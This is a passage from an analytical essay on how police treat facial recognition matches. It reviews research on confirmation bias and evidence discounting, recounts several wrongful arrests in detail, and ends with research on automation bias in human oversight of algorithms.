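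Both groups read the same evidence, so the difference comes from naming a suspect. A detective can hardly avoid doing this, because a search request or warrant application needs a name. But O'Brien's readers chose the name themselves, while a detective with a face match receives one that somebody else has chosen. People may defend their own ideas more stubbornly than borrowed ones, but they may also trust a name more when it comes from specialists with a computer. The experiment can't show which tendency is stronger.

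Naming a suspect may also have only a modest effect on which inquiries people choose. O'Brien used the same file in two experiments on accountability, where readers chose three of 25 possible next steps. Eight of the 25 concerned Briggs, so random choices would include an average of 0.96 steps about him. In one experiment, every reader had named a suspect halfway through, and the 20 with no special instructions chose an average of 1.05 steps about Briggs. In the other, no reader had named a suspect, and two similar groups averaged 1.05 and 0.95. Comparing small groups across experiments gives much weaker evidence than comparing groups within one. Still, if naming a suspect strongly narrowed people's choices, there would probably be some sign of it in these averages, and there is none.

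Results from a set of Dutch studies were similarly mixed. In *Let's find the evidence*, Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010) had people read a case file and then choose additional police investigations, some of which could incriminate the suspect and some of which could clear him. Their choices followed their first view of his guilt. They also chose incriminating investigations more often when the crime was more serious and when the evidence in the file was stronger, and those choices were associated with more convictions. Yet in all three studies, about half or fewer of the investigations people chose were incriminating.

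So the participants leaned in the direction of their beliefs without giving up on checks that might clear the suspect. The shift towards incriminating inquiries as the evidence grows stronger is still a bad sign. Once there is enough evidence to charge someone, more of it won't change the decision to charge, while a good alibi might. (A prosecutor may of course still need more evidence to win at trial.)

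The list of options probably made these people look more open-minded than they would be in a real investigation. It already included inquiries that could clear the suspect, and choosing one took no effort. A detective has to think of calling the suspect's employer, then make the call, and perhaps wait a week for the answer.

Wastell, Weeks and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Hypothesis Confirmation Behaviors in a Simulated Murder Investigation*, used a task closer to a real investigation. Participants investigated a simulated murder on a computer, choosing for themselves what to look at, and the case had a correct answer. In the second of two studies, participants who got the answer wrong tended to settle on a suspect early and then collect information that supported their choice. Those who got it right considered several suspects for longer and consulted a wider range of information.

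The first study fitted this pattern less well, because successful and unsuccessful participants did not differ in their tendency to seek confirming information. But only the unsuccessful participants stored more confirming than non-confirming information.

The simulation doesn't establish that settling early causes mistakes, because participants decided for themselves when to settle, and less careful people may have both settled early and chosen badly. O'Brien's experiment doesn't have this problem, since she decided who would name a suspect. Successful people also looked for confirmation. Looking for evidence against a suspect is a normal part of finding out whether he did it, and it does harm mainly when it replaces all other inquiry.

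### How far the findings reach

By early 2020, researchers had published about thirty studies of how people judge the evidence in a criminal case as a whole. Eighteen of them involved police or other professionals, or used real police documents. Together they make it unlikely that training protects detectives from confirmation bias. But nearly all the studies with professionals took place in Europe. Only two took place in the United States, where all the wrongful arrests described here happened. Most participants also read short written cases and faced no pressure from a victim's family or a supervisor to make an arrest.

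Several results contradict this pattern or show no effect. Price and Dahl found that, in some circumstances, students gave more weight to evidence that came later in a mock investigation. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory in which the first suspect biases how people interpret all later evidence. Fahsing and Ask told some police participants that an arrest had already been made, expecting them to think of fewer explanations for the case. The difference was not significant in two studies, though in the first the case file mentioned the arrest in only one sentence. Rassin and colleagues found that people favoured incriminating inquiries more when the crime was more serious, but O'Brien found no effect of severity on bias in one of her studies.

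Experience seems to help in some ways. Dando and Ormerod read the logs in which officers record their decisions during serious investigations. Senior officers had come up with more hypotheses early on than inexperienced ones, and they moved between hypotheses both early and late. The logs came from real cases, but they contain only the reasoning that officers chose to write down, and senior officers may be better at writing logs.

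In Rassin's *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation* (2010), however, professionals reasoned worse than students. A second suspect should usually weaken the case against the first, but police officers, prosecutors and judges found the evidence against a suspect equally incriminating whether or not they knew about another possible culprit. University students found it less incriminating when they knew about one.

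The same narrowing can affect suspect interviews, which are also searches for evidence. *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003) reports that interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it.

### Arrests without independent evidence

The best field evidence on algorithmic leads comes from the Washington Post's investigation. Its reporters identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which a search had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

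Fifteen out of 23 is nearly two-thirds, but that is a share of departments, not arrests, and a single case was apparently enough to count a department among the 15. The 23 are also the departments that kept usable records and were willing to share them, and nobody knows whether they are more or less careful than the rest. The share among all 75 departments could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 52 made such an arrest, to 89%, if all of them did.

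Police can arrest the right person even without independent evidence. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way. One pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its article. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying that officers should be free to "use common sense and available methods".

The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests it then knew of and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of these people before arresting them through basic work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union give further examples from a longer set of cases. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the man in the picture. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy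 pounds heavier than the suspect.

In some of these cases, police fail to collect evidence, as when they never ask for an alibi. In others, they already have the evidence but fail to notice it or give it weight, as when they look at a man with tattooed arms and a picture of a man without tattoos on his.

Accounts of Nijeer Parks's arrest differ on how police handled the DNA and fingerprint evidence. Yu and Wessler write that police in New Jersey did not wait for the results, which would have pointed to someone else. The Post reports that police arrested Parks even though the evidence clearly pointed to another potential suspect. If Yu and Wessler are right, the detectives stopped looking too soon, but on the Post's account they may have seen the results and arrested him anyway. A rule requiring police to wait for laboratory results would prevent only the first mistake.

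Jason Vernau's case shows how narrow a search can become even when the face match is correct. In July 2024, Miami police arrested him for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, after running an image from a bank's camera through facial recognition. He spent three days in jail. The image did show Vernau, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. According to his lawyer, police never checked his accounts or the transaction's time stamp.

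Police correctly identified Vernau in the picture, then treated the identification as proof that Vernau had committed the fraud. Only evidence about the transaction itself could have exposed the mistake. Better software or a second examiner comparing the faces would not have helped.

### Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four small children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had identified her through facial recognition as a suspect in a bank fraud case. That spring, a woman had used a fake army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was released on Christmas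 Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

The bank records already existed when the marshals arrested her, but her lawyer was the one who produced them, even though police investigating a bank fraud would seem well placed to think of them. In the Jacksonville case, Jalil Richardson's lawyer likewise found the timesheets. Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland police arrested over an assault on a bus driver, says he got out of jail only because his wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had identified him. The officer apologised and withdrew the identification.

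Lipps is suing the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew that she lived in Tennessee, that she did not match the physical description of the woman on the video, and that she had no unexplained money. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the search had used the photo on the fake card instead of the surveillance video. If that is true, the case had another gap, because the photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. No court has yet tested these claims.

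Fargo police charged Lipps with eight felonies, but she alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the facial recognition results insufficient on their own to support charges. If so, a false match doesn't lead to an arrest by itself, and a department's habits and rules may matter a good deal. She also claims that Fargo had no policy, training or supervision for facial recognition at the time.

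In the second case, someone withdrew thousands of dollars by impersonating customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020. According to Yu and Wessler, the bank's investigator sent a picture of the thief to Crimedex, a national email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

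The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from "facial recognition software", without saying who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams and that she was a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation. One unexplained match now looked like two reasons to suspect her, a recognition and another police force's interest.

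According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not check whether Williams could have been near Maryland, though her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, would have suggested she was not. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, and nobody looked into that name. The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, first in Oklahoma and then in Maryland.

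Williams's case bears on whether a lead from a machine is harder to dislodge than one from a person. Montgomery County police knew that her name came from software. From the investigator's message, police in the other two counties could have thought that a person had recognised her. Detectives in all three counties skipped the same checks, which is weak evidence that the machine's authority was not necessary for the mistake. Police in the other two counties had also heard that Williams was already a suspect elsewhere, which could have made up for any authority the word "recognized" lacked. The account also comes from the organisation that represents her.

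### What the known cases leave out

In all these cases, police followed a false lead as far as an arrest. If a detective gets a false match, calls the person's employer and drops the lead that afternoon, there is no arrest or lawsuit, and usually nothing for a reporter to find. The known cases therefore tend to leave out suspects whom police cleared early, which helps explain why the people who cleared the suspects in them were so often lawyers and relatives.

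The rate at which police fail to let go of a false match is the number of false matches that led to arrests divided by the number that reached a detective. At least 15 led to wrongful arrests that are publicly known, but nobody knows how many reached a detective. The Post reports that most departments don't have to disclose their use of facial recognition and that few keep records of it. Clearview AI, which makes a widely used program, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, but it doesn't publicly identify most of them. With so many users, 15 arrests could be a tiny fraction of the false leads. There could also have been many more wrongful arrests, because defendants who never learn that police used facial recognition can't attribute their arrests to it.

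It is also hard to infer an investigator's beliefs from the checks he skipped, because most investigations are "short and perfunctory", as Rossmo wrote in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* (2021). Often the victim identifies the offender, or patrol officers make an arrest, and little detective work follows. An investigator with many bank frauds to investigate may skip the alibi check in every case, whatever he believes about the suspect. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes from the Post's findings that the fault usually lies with the police, not the software.

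This is fair, since it was officers who left out the alibi checks. But it leaves open whether the same officers would have made those checks if a neighbour had given them the name. Finding out would require comparing the number of checks in cases that began with a face match and in similar cases that began with a tip. The Post looked only at cases with facial recognition.

Workload is a good explanation for the case of the five stolen watches but a poor one for the attack on Feldman, where the detective worked for months before he had a name and then needed only a lineup to be satisfied. A busy officer might have done little throughout. Shute's effort fell after the search, as one would expect if the name changed what he thought was left to do. He may also have run out of ideas by then, having already tried the obvious ones.

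### Is it reasonable to stop at a good suspect?

Some psychologists dispute that stopping at a viable suspect is a reasoning error. People use simple rules to make decisions in limited time, and these rules often work well. Police can't investigate every possible suspect in every crime, and more information isn't always better. Dando and Ormerod describe an investigation that slowed down because a public appeal brought in a flood of false leads. On this view, a detective who stops looking once he has a good suspect is usually right, and people call it tunnel vision only when he turns out to be wrong. Critics first made this argument in the 2000s, when reformers were already demanding an end to tunnel vision but nobody had tested it in actual investigations.

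The objection is strong where first suspects are usually guilty. For a face match, its strength depends on how often the top candidate is the offender. The invented percentages from the work-record example can illustrate what would happen if police checked the whereabouts of 100 suspects of each kind.

| Per 100 suspects | Top face candidate, 40% guilty | Suspect from a very good source, 95% guilty |
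|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects | 60 | 5 |
| Innocent suspects with a convincing record | 36 | 3 |
| Guilty suspects with a convincing record | about 1 | about 3 |
| Checks needed to find one innocent suspect with a record | about 3 | about 33 |

With the very good source, police make 33 checks for each innocent person they find, and a convincing record is about as likely to come from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. A busy department could reasonably spend its time elsewhere, at least for minor crimes. With the face match, police make about three checks for each innocent person they find. A detective who has learned from years of good tips that the first name is usually right may be following a sensible rule, but that rule doesn't work for the face match.

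The objection also treats two decisions as one, because a detective can stop looking for other suspects and still test the one he has. Police could not reasonably have investigated everybody in Fargo who might have stolen the money, but they could have asked for one woman's bank records. Most of the missing steps in the known cases were checks of this kind on the named suspect, and they would have taken a phone call or a short wait. FindLaw quotes a study's advice to avoid "premature shifts to suspect-based investigations". Following that advice requires more of police than checking where a suspect was, which a detective can do even after shifting to that suspect too early.

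Hindsight is a problem for research that starts from known wrongful convictions. It is less of a problem here because many departments already had written rules requiring officers to corroborate a match, so we can see that officers didn't do so without knowing how the case ended. O'Brien's experiments avoid the problem altogether because she compared readers of the same file, and her results don't depend on whether Briggs was guilty.

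If the suspect is innocent, ending the search for evidence early saves less than it seems to, because the police still haven't caught the offender. Woodbridge, New Jersey, paid Nijeer Parks $300,000 to settle his lawsuit but did not admit wrongdoing. The Washington Post found no sign that anyone ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched those from the scene.

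## How evidence against the lead is discounted

Besides failing to look for exculpatory evidence, police sometimes ignore it when they have it. Fortune (2025) reports that in the eight wrongful arrests the Washington Post examined, police neglected to check alibis in six and failed to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two. The last two figures may be too low, because a reporter can show that police ignored evidence only if there is some record that they had it.

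Suppose police do call a suspect's employer, who says the man was at work. A detective who still thinks the suspect is guilty could decide that the employer is mistaken or lying, or that the suspect came to work but slipped out. Or the detective could learn later that the face match was worthless and still believe the suspect is guilty. Psychologists have studied each of these reactions. Research on police has mostly tested how officers judge the reliability of evidence, while research on beliefs that persist after their basis is discredited has mainly tested students.

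### Doubting the witness

Asymmetrical scepticism means judging the same kind of evidence less reliable when it contradicts one's belief than when it supports it. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag tested for it in 49 Swedish criminal investigators with an average of ten years' experience, in a study published in 2007 and included in Ask's doctoral thesis (2006). The investigators read about a homicide whose details pointed to a woman with a motive, then read a statement from a witness who either supported the case against her or contradicted it. The witness's background and the viewing conditions were the same in both versions.

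Investigators rated a witness's statement as less reliable when it contradicted the suspect's guilt. They also thought the witness had seen the events under worse conditions, that a week's delay in coming forward mattered more, and that the statement deserved less weight. They did not rate the witness as significantly less credible. Investigators who had to finish within 20 minutes were about as sceptical as the others, but the statement had less effect on their view of the case.

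Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008), in *The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence*, extended the test to other kinds of evidence. They gave Swedish police trainees (117 of them, according to Rebelius's 2011 *Investigator bias*) a homicide case with a suspect whom police had caught near the scene, then a single piece of DNA, photographic or witness evidence that either confirmed or contradicted his guilt. The trainees rated contradictory evidence as less reliable than confirming evidence and thought of more arguments against it. One trainee might object that nobody can reliably identify a person from ten metres, while another, whose witness supported the case, wrote that at that distance one ought to see what a person looks like.

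Which side the evidence helped affected trainees' opinions of witnesses more than their opinions of DNA or photographs. The researchers call how far people can vary their interpretation of a piece of evidence and still justify it "elasticity". Trainees considered photographs about as unreliable as witnesses overall, so low reliability alone doesn't explain the difference.

The reason elasticity has this effect is less clear. One theory is that contradictory evidence causes mental discomfort, which people relieve by attacking the evidence if they can and by changing their minds if they can't. *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence* (Ask, Reinhard and colleagues, 2011) tested this in two experiments with law students and found mixed support. Contradictory witness evidence caused the most discomfort in one experiment, and the students who received it relieved their discomfort the most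 in the other. Contradictory DNA evidence caused little discomfort, possibly because the students saw no choice but to change their minds.

Elasticity puts a person wrongly selected by a face search at a disadvantage, because his alibi will often depend on a relative or colleague, the kind of evidence police find easiest to doubt. In *Impacts of Evidence on Decision-Making in Police Investigation*, 202 South Korean officers rated eyewitness evidence as less reliable than DNA, fingerprints or CCTV. Police may well think of a face match as CCTV evidence, though it is a judgment that two people look alike. A timesheet or bank record should be harder to dismiss than a wife's statement, but these experiments did not test documents.

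### When doubt is reasonable

Some of this scepticism is justified. If a detective has good grounds for thinking a suspect guilty, a witness who says otherwise is more likely to be wrong than one who agrees.

Suppose the detective is 80% sure that the suspect is guilty when a witness comes forward. Half of all such witnesses saw well and are always right, and the other half guess, with equal odds, "him" or "not him". The probability that this witness saw well falls from 50% to 29% if the witness says "not him" and rises to 62% if the witness says "him". A perfect reasoner would therefore trust the same witness less for contradicting the case, but would still lower the probability of guilt from 80% to 57%.

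The detective errs when he marks the witness down to 29% and then uses that lower figure to weigh the witness's statement. He ends up at 69% because he has used his belief in the suspect's guilt twice, once to discredit the witness and once as his starting point.

The effect reverses when the probability of guilt is below 50%. The top face candidate in the earlier example has a 40% chance of being guilty. A witness who says "not him" then has a 55% chance of having seen well, compared with 44% for a witness who says "him". A detective with only a face match should therefore trust a witness who clears the suspect slightly more than one who incriminates him.

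The Swedish files did contain reasons to suspect someone, so part of the difference in ratings may have been rational. But trainees in the 2008 study who received contradictory evidence also gave lower ratings to that type of evidence in general, which is harder to justify because one witness in a fictional homicide is a very poor reason to trust witnesses less in other cases.

### A preference for guilt

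Belief in a suspect's guilt may not be the only reason police discount evidence, since they also want to solve the case. In 2010, Marksteiner and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by leading some of 107 Swedish police trainees to think a homicide suspect was guilty and others to think he was innocent. Each trainee then read an incriminating or an exonerating witness statement. Those who thought the suspect was guilty rated the incriminating witness as more reliable, as usual. Those who thought he was innocent rated both kinds of witness about equally.

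The second group should have doubted the incriminating witness if belief alone caused the scepticism, or the exonerating witness if only the wish to close the case mattered. The two effects may have cancelled out. But with only about 27 trainees in each version, the test could have missed a real difference, so the result is only suggestive.

An earlier experiment in Ask's thesis fits the idea that police lean towards guilt. Students interpreted a homicide file in line with whichever hypothesis they received, but 50 experienced investigators interpreted it as incriminating either way. If this pattern holds generally, a false match that names a suspect is harder to correct than a false result that clears one.

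Investigators can also fail to respond to evidence without finding fault with it. In another of Ask's experiments, 61 investigators first wrote about something that had made them either angry or sad. The sad ones thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when a later witness supported the case than when the witness contradicted it. The angry ones' judgments did not depend on which statement they had read. Rebelius reports a similar effect among 104 experienced investigators. Those who had read that a good investigator is efficient worked faster and were less open to a late witness statement than those who had read that a good investigator is thorough.

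### Making the evidence fit

People can also accept contradictory evidence as reliable but reinterpret what it means. The main theory of how this happens is coherence-based reasoning, developed by Dan Simon and colleagues. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes a network in which each fact and each possible conclusion has a strength. Facts strengthen one another when they support the same conclusion and weaken one another when they support rival ones. The network settles when the winning conclusion and the facts that support it are strong and the rest are weak. In this model, people draw conclusions from the evidence, but their view of the evidence also shifts to fit the conclusion.

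A small invented example shows how the feedback works. Let *m* be a detective's confidence in a face match, *a* his confidence in an alibi and *g* how far he leans towards guilt, with 0 as neutral. On their own merits the match rates 0.6 and the alibi 0.4:

*m = 0.6 + 0.5g*

*a = 0.4 − 0.5g*

*g = 0.5m − 0.5a*

If his conclusion had no effect on how he saw the evidence, *g* would be 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. With the feedback, the three equations settle at *g* = 0.2, *m* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3. He has learned nothing new, but he leans twice as far towards guilt, and what was nearly a tie between the match and the alibi now looks like a clear win for the match. (Published models have many more elements and cap how strong each can become.)

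Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, showed the effect in college students. The students rated arguments one by one before they saw a complex legal case, then again after they had reached a verdict. Their ratings shifted in favour of the arguments that supported their verdict. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read found that the shifts also included feelings. Changing participants' emotions towards a person in the case also changed how they interpreted the facts.

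*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that when people changed their verdict, their view of the facts changed too, so coherence-based reasoning is not the same as stubbornness. A detective who decides that a suspect is innocent may then find the alibi convincing and the face match poor, and may sincerely wonder how anyone could have thought otherwise.

As the witness example shows, a well-founded conclusion is a good reason to reassess a doubtful piece of evidence, so Simon and Read are too strict in holding that reasoning should run only from evidence to conclusions. But counting the reassessed evidence as new support for the conclusion is a mistake, and it is how *g* doubled.

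### From first belief to final belief

Steve Charman and colleagues studied this process in American police in 2017. According to FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), 89 officers with an average of 20 years' experience took part online. Each read about a homicide in which DNA or eyewitness evidence incriminated the suspect, exonerated him or was neutral, and estimated how likely he was to be guilty. They then judged four ambiguous items: an alibi, a handwriting comparison, an informant's story and the suspect's likeness to a composite picture of the culprit. Afterward, they estimated the likelihood of his guilt again.

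The more strongly officers suspected him at the start, the more they believed the informant and the more similar they found the handwriting and the faces. Those judgments in turn predicted their final estimates. Charman calls this a "bias snowball effect". The face comparison is especially relevant here because police who receive a face match usually go on to compare the faces themselves.

Officers' first beliefs did not predict how strong they thought the alibi was. This exception makes it harder to use the study to explain why police dismiss alibis. The link between first beliefs and later judgments is also partly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned which evidence each officer saw first, but a naturally suspicious officer would give high ratings throughout, even if the first belief had no effect on later judgments.

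Average estimates rose from first to last in every group except the one that began with incriminating DNA, where they may have had little room to rise. Charman and colleagues had not expected this increase. Even officers who had started with exonerating evidence ended up more suspicious, although everything they saw afterwards was ambiguous. This need not be an error if each of the four items did point slightly towards guilt. But it means that a case file can become more persuasive as it grows, even if no single item in it would be persuasive on its own.

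The order of evidence may matter too. In *The Effect of Confirmation Bias on Criminal Investigative Decision Making*, Wallace (2015) gave 166 American officers sexual assault cases with the evidence in different orders. Officers who saw the exculpatory evidence first were less convinced of guilt. When a case starts with a face match, the exculpatory evidence nearly always comes later. Wallace also reports less confirmation bias among experienced investigators, but the study measured bias only by how guilty they thought the suspect was, so the experienced investigators may just have been less suspicious.

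### Keeping a belief without its basis

In classic experiments on belief perseverance in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, then explained that they had decided these results in advance, regardless of the students' answers. Students told they had done well still rated their performance and ability higher than those told they had done badly. Observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the students. Explaining belief perseverance to the students removed most of the effect on how they saw themselves.

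One likely reason is that people explain what they are told, and keep the explanation after learning that what they were told was false. A student told she did well, for example, might recall that she has always been good at reading people. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people invented evidence about whether risk-takers make good firefighters. After learning that the evidence was fictitious, those who had written an explanation for the connection still believed in it more firmly than those who had not.

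Later studies of how retracted information continues to influence people used situations closer to an investigation. In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard had caused the fire, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke. When Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in 2020, they found that false information had only a small influence on average after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, and better when its original source withdrew it.

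Police have a further problem that these readers did not. A face match leads to other evidence, such as a lineup pick, which stays in the file after the match is discredited. Suppose a detective learns that the search was faulty and its result meaningless. The suspect is then one of, say, 100,000 men who could have committed the crime. Even if the pick has a likelihood ratio of 12, it raises the probability of his guilt only to about 0.01%. A detective who thinks "we still have the witness" is relying on evidence that was convincing only because of the match.

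### Alonzo Sawyer

Most wrongful arrests leave little record of how police handled exculpatory evidence. Sawyer's arrest left more because police collected much of that evidence themselves. The dates come from Press's New Yorker article, *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?*

A man attacked a Maryland bus driver, LaDonna Wilson, on March 26, 2022. An analyst ran a face search on a still from the surveillance video, and two days later Sawyer was a person of interest. On March 29, his probation officer, Arron Daugherty, told police that the man in the pictures looked like Sawyer but said he wasn't certain. A detective then showed Daugherty the video, and Daugherty signed a statement identifying Sawyer. Sawyer says that they had met only twice and that he wore a face mask both times.

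Police arrested Sawyer on March 31. When he denied being in a confrontation on a bus, an officer pointed to the pictures and asked, "Then who was this?", which an innocent man could not be expected to know. The same day, two officers visited his sister-in-law, who said she had seen him asleep on her couch that morning and he was still asleep after the time of the attack. They searched her home and found none of the attacker's clothes. The next day, Wilson looked at a lineup that included Sawyer, ticked "no" under his picture and wrote, "Not the person who assaulted me."

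Within about a day of Sawyer's arrest, police had an alibi for him, their search had turned up nothing useful, and the victim, Wilson, had rejected him in a lineup. The lineup sheet and the detective's account of the search are both on record. Sawyer stayed in jail, where he heard that Daugherty had identified him but not that Wilson had rejected him.

A rejection is weaker evidence than a pick, since witnesses often fail to recognise guilty people. On the earlier illustrative figures, 40% of witnesses don't pick a guilty suspect and 70% don't pick an innocent look-alike. If the probability of guilt started at 40%, a relative's alibi and a rejection of this strength would lower it to 11%. If a probation officer in Daugherty's position would confirm 90% of guilty suspects and 60% of innocent ones, his identification would then raise the probability to only 16%.

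Police apparently trusted a man who hardly knew what Sawyer looked like over a woman who had come face to face with her attacker. This looks like asymmetrical scepticism, but nobody has published the officers' reasons, and the transit police did not make them available to Press. Press suspects that the face match had already convinced them, but Daugherty's signature, which came from a person rather than an algorithm, is an equally good explanation.

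His change of mind also had more effect than Wilson's. On April 4 he had a visit from Sawyer's wife, who brought better photographs. She is the only source for the claim that he told her police had suggested to him that the man on the video was Sawyer. On April 5 he emailed the detective that he now had doubts. Sawyer left jail a few days later, and prosecutors dismissed the charges on April 29. Police eventually arrested another man, who was about twenty years younger and seven inches shorter than Sawyer.

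### Trevis Williams, Jason Killinger and Alvi Choudhury

Police had a description that did not fit Trevis Williams before they arrested him. A woman in Manhattan to whom a man had exposed himself in February 2025 described a man much shorter and lighter than Williams. According to ZME Science, the face search returned six possible matches, all of them Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Williams, the woman picked him from a lineup, and a detective noted, "Confident it is him."

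A frightened witness may badly misjudge a person's height. But if the detectives thought she was this wrong about his size, they also had reason to give less weight to her picking his face. Accepting the pick while setting aside the description would be asymmetrical scepticism towards a single witness. There is no published record of how they reconciled the two.

When Williams saw the still, he swore it wasn't him, and a detective answered, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you." Guilty and innocent suspects both deny things, so a denial barely changes the probability of guilt. The reply would have been reasonable if Williams had offered only his word, but he was also visibly the wrong size. Phone records later confirmed that he had been in Brooklyn, driving home from work at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charge in July.

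Jason Killinger's arrest is an example of an officer reinterpreting contrary evidence to fit a match. In September 2023, the facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched him with a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer his valid driving licence. According to his lawsuit, the officer accepted that the licence might be real but thought Killinger had obtained it under a false name, and arrested him. Fingerprints at the jail confirmed that he was Killinger.

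The officer's theory was possible but very improbable. If one banned gambler in a thousand carries a genuine licence in somebody else's name, and nearly every innocent customer carries one in their own, then an officer who was 99% sure of the match should have been only about 9% sure after seeing the licence. Killinger's case also shows the limits of elasticity as a guide, because an official document with a photograph ought to be among the hardest kinds of evidence to stretch, yet the officer explained it away.

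Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on January 8, 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the man in the video looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. He also says he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for almost ten hours.

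The force admits that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denies that it was unlawful. It says the investigating officers compared the pictures and judged for themselves that he was the man. If so, they looked at a bearded man and a clean-shaven one who seemed much younger, and saw the same person. That fits Charman's finding that officers who already suspect someone see a stronger likeness, though these officers might have reached the same opinion without the match.

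Choudhury's account of what happened next fits none of the three processes. He says officers at the station laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him, and the officers who came to interview him said they already knew he wasn't the suspect. The force has not confirmed either claim. If he is right, everyone who looked at the evidence accepted that he wasn't the suspect, and he was still in a cell because nobody had yet released him.

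## Whether a machine source carries more authority than a human one

Police can develop tunnel vision without a computer, as the Schiedam case shows. Software may supply more false names than people do, and it picks people who look like the offender. But it changes how police treat a name only if they are more reluctant to drop the name because software supplied it.

The claim is that investigators abandon a suspect less readily if software named him than if a person did, when both sources have the same stated accuracy and the same exculpatory evidence arrives. The claim specifies equal accuracy because it is reasonable to be slower to give up a name from a more accurate source. The work record that lowers a suspect's probability from 40% to 3% in the earlier example would lower it only to 49% if it started at 95%.

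A suspect named by software could be harder to clear for two reasons. The detective might start out surer of his guilt, or might give the alibi less weight. The formula for updating odds can separate the two if the likelihood ratio gets an exponent *w*, the weight the detective gives the evidence:

*odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^w*

The weight *w* that a detective gives an alibi ranges from 0 (ignored) to 1 (full weight). Suppose a human examiner names a man, the detective starts at a 40% probability of guilt, and the man's alibi is a work record with a likelihood ratio of 1/20. If the detective gives the record full weight, the probability falls to 3%. If software names the man and the detective starts at 60% for that reason, it falls to 7%. If the detective starts at 40% but gives the record only half its weight (*w* = 0.5), it falls to 13%. Accurate information about the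 software could correct the 60% starting point, but it would help less when a detective gives the record too little weight. An experiment that measures only final opinions can't distinguish these two mistakes.

### Reasons to expect more deference to software

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks with automated aids that were set up to be wrong while other instruments were right. Some people missed problems that the aid failed to flag, which researchers call errors of omission. Others followed the aid's recommendation even though the instruments contradicted it, which they call errors of commission. Arresting a man with a good alibi because of a face match would be an error of commission.

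Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, take two explanations from this literature: people regard automated systems as superior, and they prefer to avoid demanding mental work. They also describe a "moral buffer", in which people feel that the machine is in charge and so feel less responsible for the result.

Software's advice can have a large effect on people's decisions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable. It also cites figures for RisCanvi, a program that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials overrule the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% may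 make officials look more deferential than they are, because it covers all of the program's ratings and they may have had good reason to accept most of the low ones.

Most of this research compares people who have an automated aid with people who have none, or good automated advice with bad. It shows that people make mistakes by following software, but they might have made the same mistakes by following a colleague. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm and concluded that people can't reliably do so. If that is right, it weakens the case for the "lead only" rule, but people can be poor at catching software's errors without trusting software more than they trust each other.

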